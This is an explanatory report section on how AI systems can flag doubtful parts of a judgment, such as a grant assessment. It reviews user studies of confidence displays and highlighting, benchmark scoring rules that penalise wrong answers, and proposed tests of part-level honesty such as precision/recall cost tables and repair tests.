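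Another approach is to use recorded or simulated human answers for the parts the model hands back, complete the judgment, and reward the final verdict minus a penalty for asking. This would account for overlapping errors and for each part's effect on the verdict without anyone estimating weights. But a single reward doesn't show which handover helped, and five parts can be kept or handed back in 32 combinations. To isolate the effect of one handover, training could compare two versions of the same assessment that differ only in whether the user supplied the delivery forecast. The model would also have to learn to leave its verdict open until the answer arrives, for example by writing "fund if the team is likely to deliver, otherwise reject".

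## What people do with the parts that are flagged

Even a well-chosen flag helps only if the user understands it and responds sensibly. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studied how people interpret reliability information about whole chatbot answers. The study included interviews with eight users, a survey of 1,000 American adults who use AI at least once a month, and an experiment with 5,151 people.

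### How people read a confidence figure

The interviewees all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a figure such as 85% means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its work. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

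For the grant model, the first two readings give very different numbers. All five parts are right in 46% of applications, but 87% of the parts are right on average. A user who takes "46% confident" to mean that about half of the assessment is accurate will trust the budget check far too little.

In the survey, 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about a health question. But asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways to check an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources.

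In the experiment, each person saw one answer about plant care, a physics calculation or a drug dose. The answer came with a confidence indicator, sources, both or neither. The stated confidence was high or low regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people rated answers with high confidence 0.15 points more accurate than answers with low confidence. They rated right answers only about 0.15 points above wrong ones, so the arbitrary confidence level influenced them about as much as whether the answer was right. Most interviewees had preferred percentages to labels such as "high", but percentages produced the lowest trust in the experiment.

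Once people learned whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Trust held up less well when the stated confidence had been high, perhaps partly because trust had started higher. These are all ratings of a screenshot, so they don't show whether a low confidence figure would lead a funder to call and check the answer.

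### Highlighting doubtful words and claims

Other experiments mark the doubtful part itself. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one with 30 programmers. Highlighting words the model had given a low probability didn't help them, but highlighting the places that other programmers had needed to change made them faster. The researchers had found those places by watching nine people correct the same code, which a developer can't do for every new program.

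In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. People answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The logic advice was right half the time. One group saw it with improbable words highlighted as uncertain, and another saw it with a general reminder to verify it. The table covers the logic questions on which the advice contradicted a person's first answer.

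| Form of the advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| General reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |

Highlighting made people significantly more likely to reject bad advice. It may also have made them less likely to follow good advice, though that difference could be due to chance. People took longer with highlighting, and their final answers were no more accurate. The general reminder produced a better balance between rejecting bad advice and following good advice, even though it contained no information about where the advice was weak. Nothing improved that balance on the jars.

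Whether highlighting helps depends on how often the advice is wrong. If good and bad advice are equally common, the rates in the table mean that people decide correctly in 55% of disagreements without highlighting and 57% with it. If 87% of the advice were good, as with the grant model's parts, people would decide correctly in 63% of disagreements without highlighting and 53% with it. Experiments in which half the advice is wrong therefore make caution look more useful than it would be with a mostly reliable model.

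Poor highlights can't be the whole problem, because *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) used highlights based on human fact-checking. The 148 participants, all employees of one company, each read four ChatGPT biographies in which 43% of the claims were false on average. After each biography, they judged whether one claim was correct and could open the person's Wikipedia page to check. People who saw the false claims highlighted in orange judged 66% of the claims correctly, compared with 78% for those who saw no highlighting. They also opened Wikipedia less often (37% compared with 58%). Neither difference is statistically significant, but anyone who had rejected the orange claims and accepted the others should have been right nearly every time.

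Do and Geyer got better results by hiding the false claims. Accuracy was 86% when they cut these claims and 90% when they replaced them with vaguer statements, and people trusted the system more. But they knew which claims were false, whereas a real filter also removes true ones. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) compares such errors to those of a spam filter. A user can easily delete spam that gets through, but may never learn about a genuine message that the filter hid.

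### Adding a reason and a next step

Flags with explanations have done better. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people checked two long AI answers before passing them to a teammate, and could make only five checks per answer. In one answer, every sentence had a label of low, medium or high support. In the other, the system marked smaller doubtful passages, ranked them, explained what might be wrong with each, and suggested how to check it. Both versions used the same trained predictor to estimate reliability.

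With the detailed flags, people finished in 22 minutes on average instead of 29, and wasted 0.13 instead of 1.75 of their five checks on passages without errors. They also wrote better notes for the teammate. Their verdicts on the passages they checked were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% with the sentence labels, but this difference wasn't significant. The flags seem to have helped people more in deciding where to look than in judging what they found. People also kept some independence, choosing the system's main suggestion in only 43 of 90 checks.

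*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for code. Its assistant highlights a few decisions in the code it writes, such as which function protects a password, and offers alternatives with a short explanation of each. Eighteen programmers completed two tasks with it and two with an ordinary assistant based on the same model. Their code averaged 2.7 security vulnerabilities with the highlights and 3.9 without, a reduction of 31%. They also took 76 seconds to accept a suggestion instead of 36, and the extra time probably explains part of the improvement. The researchers chose tasks on which the model was likely to write insecure code, so the gain would be smaller on safer ones.

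### Trusting the unflagged parts too much

A flag on one part can make the other parts look approved. Six of Mei and colleagues' 18 participants worried that the marks fragmented or narrowed their reading. One said that if an error appeared in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a developer who uses AI assistants said that security had become a lower priority and that he no longer read the code line by line. He was describing AI code in general, so flags would have to overcome an existing habit of not reading closely.

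In Anaya González and colleagues' experiment, programmers often accepted a highlighted alternative that stopped a program from opening files outside a permitted folder, but none of them closed a related loophole involving links that point to other files. The one person who fixed the whole problem was using the ordinary assistant and had consulted outside documentation. Programmers who dealt with the highlighted risk may have thought the job was finished.

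Marks that reassure readers may carry the same danger. *HoT* (2025) tested answers that highlight the facts they use from the question. People checked these answers almost 25% faster than plain ones, but were worse at recognising wrong answers.

In the grant example, at least one of the four unflagged parts is wrong in 23% of applications. The report could give this figure, and the funder could have someone check a randomly chosen unflagged part in every few applications. These checks would also show whether the figure was still accurate.

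### Flags that come too often

When Anaya González and colleagues highlighted every point where the model was uncertain, people in their early trials found the highlights overwhelming. Many of these points, such as the name of a variable, didn't matter, so the researchers had a second model estimate how important each choice was and kept only the important ones. Participants in Mei and colleagues' study also complained that the sentence labels marked too much text to show them where to start.

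These complaints are about clutter on a single screen. Fatigue, in which people learn over weeks to ignore warnings, is harder to study, and none of the experiments described here lasted longer than a single session. In interviews for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that the software never indicates when its output is uncertain, and physicians worried that it would produce too many false positives.

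Results from daily practice at one hospital are more encouraging. *RadCLARE* describes a system that highlights errors in radiologists' reports and suggests corrections. Monthly error rates in finished reports fell after the hospital introduced it in June 2023. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and the system checks doctors' work instead of its own, but the drop suggests that the radiologists acted on at least some of the alerts.

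Limiting the number of flags is the obvious remedy, and it may miss few errors. If the grant model flags only the 50 weaker delivery forecasts from the earlier example, which are right 30% of the time, 35 of the flags are correct. Flagging the 50 stronger forecasts as well adds only five correct flags, and a user who saw that second batch might start to ignore the first.

### People who are worse than the model at the flagged part

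Flags can lead people to rely on their own judgment, which may be worse than the model's. Bo and colleagues' participants got only 36% of the logic questions right on their own, while the advice was right half the time. In the jar-estimation task, highlighting reduced how often people adopted good advice from 47% to 30%. The highlights cast doubt on the advice without giving people a better way to estimate. Some people may also not notice that they need help. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), some participants dismissed or overlooked explanations when they felt confident they understood the topic.

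Giving users evidence along with the question can help them answer it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims with 61% accuracy without evidence and 79% with retrieved passages. They reached 87% with a correct explanation from ChatGPT, but did worse than chance with a wrong one. A model that leaves a part for the user to decide because its own answer may be wrong should therefore supply evidence, and be cautious about adding a persuasive argument for that answer.

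Anaya González and colleagues' results suggest that people don't need to be experts to benefit from highlighting. Their programmers rated their own knowledge of software security at 2.1 out of 5 on average. With the ordinary assistant, they all stored passwords insecurely, because it never suggested the safer methods. The highlighted version listed those methods and explained the differences. If the user would still do worse than the model, the calculation in the previous section favours leaving the flagged part to the model.

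### Two reports on the same application

Suppose the grant model gives its user this report:

> Fund. Low confidence.

Like the bare "46% confident", this doesn't show the user what to check. A more useful report would be:

> I recommend funding the application if you expect the team to deliver, and rejecting it otherwise. I expect the team to deliver, but only about 60% of my past forecasts of this kind were right, and the application has no record of the team's earlier projects. The funders of its last two projects could tell you whether the team finished them. The other four parts look sound, but at least one of them turns out to be wrong in about 23% of applications.

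Naming the doubtful part is the element with the most evidence, but highlighting alone had mixed results. Mei and colleagues tested it together with a reason, a suggested check and a ranked list, so their experiment can't separate the effects. Ten of their 18 participants said the guidance helped them decide what to ask a model or look for on a webpage. Eight found the explanations too long or repetitive, and one cared most about why the system doubted a passage. If space is short, the reason is probably worth keeping.

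The phrase "60 in 100 of my past forecasts" is meant to prevent the misreadings that Warren and colleagues found. Their interviewees asked for explanations of this kind, but the experiment didn't include one. None of the experiments tested a verdict that depends on the user's answer, or a stated error rate for the unflagged parts. Bo and colleagues' general reminder is the most similar to the report's last sentence, and it helped on the logic questions. But their participants saw the reminder at most four times, while a funder would read nearly the same sentence on every application.

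## How to test honesty about single parts

The more useful of the two reports contains claims that a funder can't check just by reading the report, such as "the other four parts look sound". Testing these claims requires applications where the correct answer to each part is known. Existing benchmarks are little help, because most give no credit for admitting doubt, and most of the others score a single confidence level for the whole answer.

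*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten influential benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but possibly less than for a reply with factual errors. Splitting a task into parts doesn't remove the problem, because benchmarks that grade the parts usually mark each one right or wrong too. Such a test favours guessing at the delivery forecast over leaving it to the user, as does training that rewards only correct answers.

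### What a penalty for wrong answers changes

Kalai and colleagues ran two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table gives their results per 100 questions, with the scores that different penalties would produce.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Wrong | 20.8 | 76.8 |
| Declined | 63.2 | 2.6 |
| Score with no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
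| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but a penalty of 0.1 points per wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, declining every question would score higher than either model. Much of the difference in accuracy came from how willing each model was to guess. When told that only right answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

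Kalai and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to include the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. They tested the idea on GPT-5 and three other models with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. When the prompt had no scoring rule, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt included the rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the prompt included a penalty of 3 or 9 points, so they were still guessing too often.

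Some developers already penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues trace a recent "net score", which adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. If this score were applied to the whole grant verdict, the model would do better to give no verdict, because giving one would score 0.46 − 0.54 = −0.08 on average. If it were applied to each part, the model would do better to keep even the delivery forecast, which would score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong part, the forecast would lose 0.6 points on average and the account of earlier research would gain 0.6, so the model would score best by leaving only the forecast open.

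### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

A fixed penalty suits only users with one particular tolerance for error. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, average over all of them. Their Behavioral Alignment Score uses the payoffs of the confidence targets described earlier, for a user who accepts an answer only if the model's confidence *q* is at least the target. Averaged evenly over all targets between 0 and 1, the payoff is

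*q* for a right answer, and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score at a stated confidence of *q* is *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). This is highest when *q* = *p*, so the score rewards honesty. It also penalizes confident errors far more than the Brier score does. A wrong answer scores −1.40 at a confidence of 0.90 and −3.62 at 0.99. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which applies the score to agents, warns that a single failure at near-certain confidence can dominate the result. A test with few parts should therefore also report how many errors had very high confidence.

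Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues scored twelve models, all now superseded. On SimpleQA, all twelve scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. The score also distinguished models that were similar on other measures. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same calibration error on SimpleQA (68.1 and 68.8 percentage points) and were about equally good at ranking their answers. But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

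Adjusting Llama's confidence to match its accuracy on a separate set of answers cut the calibration error to 1.5 points and raised the score to 0.024. But Llama got 19.4% of the questions right, and stating 19.4% confidence for every answer would score about 0.020. The adjusted confidence matched Llama's accuracy on average but hardly helped a user choose which answers to accept.

The same can happen with parts. If the grant model gives 0.87 as its reliability on all five parts, it scores 0.60 on average, compared with 0.66 if it gives its true reliability on each. On the delivery forecast alone, the scores are 0.05 and 0.23 respectively. A test should report results separately for each kind of part, because an average over all parts makes the difference look small.

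### AwarenessBench

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, tested 18 models on 15 abilities that they group under awareness. Three of the abilities concern a model's knowledge of its own performance or reasoning, and the one they call meta-monitoring comes closest to a test of parts. The model solves a problem containing 8 to 12 conditions, at least one of them irrelevant, and then lists the conditions it used. If *G* is the set of necessary conditions and *R* is the model's list, the score is

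F1 = 2|*G* ∩ *R*| / (|*G*| + |*R*|)

A model that lists eight conditions, including six of the seven necessary ones, scores 12/15, or 0.80. Models with higher overall awareness scores tended to score slightly lower on this measure.

The test requires a model to list each input to its reasoning, which few benchmarks do. But it counts only problems that the model solved, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can find the faulty part of a wrong solution. It also compares the list with the conditions the problem requires, so a model could produce a perfect list by rereading the problem, whatever it had relied on when solving it.

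The other two abilities concern whole answers, and a model can score well on both by following a simple rule. One score is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points, so a model that always states its average accuracy gets 100. For the other, models are asked whether they can solve each question, and the score is the percentage of these replies that are correct. A model that can solve 90% of the questions gets 90 by always replying "yes".

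Li, Xu and colleagues also gave 153 of the questions to 36 people. The best model matched the best human group, a group of engineers, in overall score. On metacognition, however, the average score of even the lowest-scoring group beat the median model by 18%. The best model on the full benchmark was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models may have closed this gap.

### What a test of parts needs

A test of single parts needs a label for every part, including the ones the model doesn't flag. Labelers shouldn't see the flags, or they may look harder for errors in the flagged parts. The test also needs some judgments with no errors, to measure false alarms, and a list of parts from an independent source, to reveal omissions.

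The results mean little without a comparison with simple rules, such as flagging the delivery forecast on every application. In 100 applications, this rule produces 100 flags, 40 of them correct, and catches 40 of the 65 wrong parts. A model that matches these figures may not be using any details of the individual application. To show that it is, it must flag bad forecasts more often than good ones.

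Another rule a model could follow is to flag the last step, which often inherits earlier mistakes, so the test should compare steps in the same position, as Theron did. A third is to flag whatever other models find hard. Kim and Moon's partial correlation removes this shared difficulty, although a user may be content with a flag that reflects only that. Comparing self-knowledge across kinds of part also requires correcting for skill. Servajean and Servajean used a ratio for this, and Liu and colleagues describe newer measures that make fewer statistical assumptions and estimate how much information confidence gives about correctness.

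The test must also check that the model flags the right part. If one of five parts is wrong, a model that flags one at random will find the error 20% of the time, but a grader who checks only whether the model expressed doubt would always give it full credit. For chains of reasoning, the natural target is the first step that contains an error, as in ProcessBench.

### Counting flags and the cost of checking them

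Suppose a test covers 1,000 parts, of which 100 are wrong. The model flags 150 parts, and 60 of them are wrong. Its *precision*, the share of flagged parts that are wrong, is 60/150 = 40%. Its *recall*, the share of wrong parts that it flags, is 60/100 = 60%.

Whether these flags are worth having depends on the cost of a check. The table assumes that each missed error costs 1 unit and that a check always corrects any error present. The last three columns give the total cost of checks and missed errors.

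| What gets flagged | Precision | Recall | A check costs 0.02 | A check costs 0.2 | A check costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Everything | 10% | 100% | 20 | 200 | 500 |
| 150 parts at random | 10% | 15% | 88 | 115 | 160 |
| The model's 150 parts | 40% | 60% | 43 | 70 | 115 |

Users should check every part when checking takes very little effort, only the flagged parts when it takes a moderate amount, and nothing when it takes a lot. If effort is measured as a fraction of the harm from a missed error, the test results put the middle range between 0.047, the error rate among unflagged parts (40 of 850), and 0.40, the model's precision. If users correct only 70% of the errors they check, the upper limit falls to 0.28. A single score like F1 can't show this range because it doesn't depend on how much effort a check takes.

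The number of wrong parts in a test limits how precisely it can measure recall. With 100 wrong parts, a measured recall of 60% is compatible with a true value from about 50% to 70%. The grant model makes only five budget errors per 100 applications, so measuring its recall on budgets this precisely would take 2,000 applications. Planting errors takes less work, but a planted error may be easier to notice than a natural one.

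### The repair test

Precision and recall treat all parts as equally important, but a repair test measures whether correcting a flagged part improves the verdict. The tester replaces the flagged part with the correct answer, has the model redo everything that depends on it, and compares the new verdict with the right one.

The tester needs several comparisons to interpret the result, because a model sometimes reaches a different verdict just by trying again, and correcting any part might prompt it to look more carefully. The made-up figures below are for applications where the verdict is wrong and one of the five parts is wrong. In this example, the model flags the wrong part 60% of the time.

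| What the tester does | Verdicts that become right |
|---|---|
| Has the model try again | 10% |
| Supplies the correct answer for a random part | 23% |
| Supplies the correct answer for the flagged part | 48% |
| Supplies the correct answer for the part labelled wrong | 74% |

The flags achieve (48 − 23)/(74 − 23), or about half, of the possible improvement over random choice. If the last row were also close to 10%, the verdict would hardly depend on the listed parts, and even perfect flags wouldn't help. The repair test can therefore also detect an unfaithful split.

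The correction has to contain only the answer to that part. In the bird experiments, the corrected concepts also carried information about the species. The test should also include verdicts that were already right, because Theron's models often abandoned correct reasoning when he inserted doubts into it.

Repairs can mislead when a judgment has several errors. If the grant model overestimates the cost of equipment and underestimates salaries by the same amount, the total is right by luck, and correcting only one error makes the total wrong. The tester can correct the flagged parts together as well as one at a time, though a long chain of reasoning has too many combinations to try.

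### Weak skills hidden by a good average

When the grant model gives every part 87% confidence, its errors cancel out in the average. *Multicalibration* addresses this by requiring confidence to match accuracy within each of many groups, including overlapping groups. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) shows why the choice of groups matters.

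They first calibrated a predictor of whether Qwen3-8B's answers were right, separately for each topic. Among computer security answers given a confidence between 70% and 80%, the predictor looked very well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. They then split these answers by whether the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning. Accuracy was 50.0% when it had and 90.6% when it hadn't, but average confidence was about 76% in both groups. The predictor was therefore overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, and the errors cancelled out in the combined average. The groups are small, with only 53 answers in the second, but similar patterns appeared in other topics.

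Their method starts with any confidence score and a set of labelled answers. A language model reads each piece of reasoning and answers fixed questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. The replies define groups, which the researchers use alongside the topics. An algorithm then looks for the combination of group and confidence level with the largest value of

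(share of all answers) × (confidence − accuracy)²

It replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy, then repeats the search until the error in every group is small. Each correction lowers the average Brier score on the labelled data by exactly this value.

For example, if the grant model states 0.87 for all 500 parts, its Brier score is 0.1131. Delivery forecasts are a fifth of the parts and their accuracy is 0.60, so correcting them first lowers the score by 0.2 × 0.27² = 0.0146. Correcting the other four kinds lowers it to 0.0945, the figure given earlier for a model that states its actual accuracy on each kind of part. To lower the score further, the algorithm needs a group that contains only some of the delivery forecasts, such as those where the model found no record of earlier projects.

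On four sets of questions, adding the groups based on reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% compared with using topics alone. Those groups also improved calibration within topics when the algorithm had no information about topics. The method works even if the reasoning isn't faithful, as long as features of the reasoning correlate with errors. Fedorova and colleagues don't use the scores to train the model, so training doesn't reward the model for changing its reasoning to improve them.

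The experiments score whole answers, but a developer could apply the method to parts of answers by grouping the parts by kind. The main obstacle is the number of labels needed. Estimating an accuracy near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 labels, so five kinds of part at ten confidence levels could require 5,000 labelled parts. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that a strong language model could supply missing labels, but caution that its judgments may not match people's. Labels from trivia questions also may not suit other subjects. The method corrects only the model's confidence, not the weak skill, so someone still has to decide what to do about that skill.

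### Parts without an agreed answer

The outcome can serve as the label for a forecast, but it takes time to arrive and one outcome is weak evidence, so a tester should score the stated probabilities over many teams. Past projects provide outcomes sooner, if they finished after the model's training data ends. But they are a biased sample, because nobody knows whether the rejected teams would have delivered. A funder could reduce this bias by funding a few borderline applications at random.

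No outcome settles an ethical question, such as whether a trial's risk to patients is acceptable, so the tester could use the range of views on a panel as the label. Under Lail's method, the model would predict how the panel divides, and the tester could compare the prediction with the actual votes. If the model predicts an even split and the panel splits evenly, the model has reported the disagreement accurately, though the vote doesn't establish who is right. The tester can also change a detail that should make no difference, such as the applicants' university. If the model's ethical assessment changes, that assessment is unreliable whichever answer is correct.

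Research taste, such as judging whether a question is worth asking, has elements of both. Later citations and replications are evidence, but they take years to arrive and depend partly on who received funding. Experts can rank pairs of proposals without seeing the model's choice, and a second group can rank the same pairs to measure how much experts agree.

Having a language model write the criteria would be cheaper, but it could make judgments less accurate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites an experiment with 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written criteria with human ones improved the accuracy of judgments by 27% on average. It also cites an experiment in which GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge was 55.6% without criteria and 42.9% with simple model-written ones. Some judgments don't suit criteria at all, according to the survey.

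Testers can do without experts by writing questions whose answers they already know. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist, so any confident description must be invented. Models respond to these much as they do to rare but real concepts, for which a reliable answer is often hard to find. A tester could add a citation of a nonexistent study to a grant application and check whether the model flags its account of that study. This would test the model's account of earlier research, but it can't establish whether the proposed research is worth funding. If two groups of experts agree on that no more often than chance, the tester can't mark the model's answer right or wrong, and the model should leave the question to the funder however confident it is.
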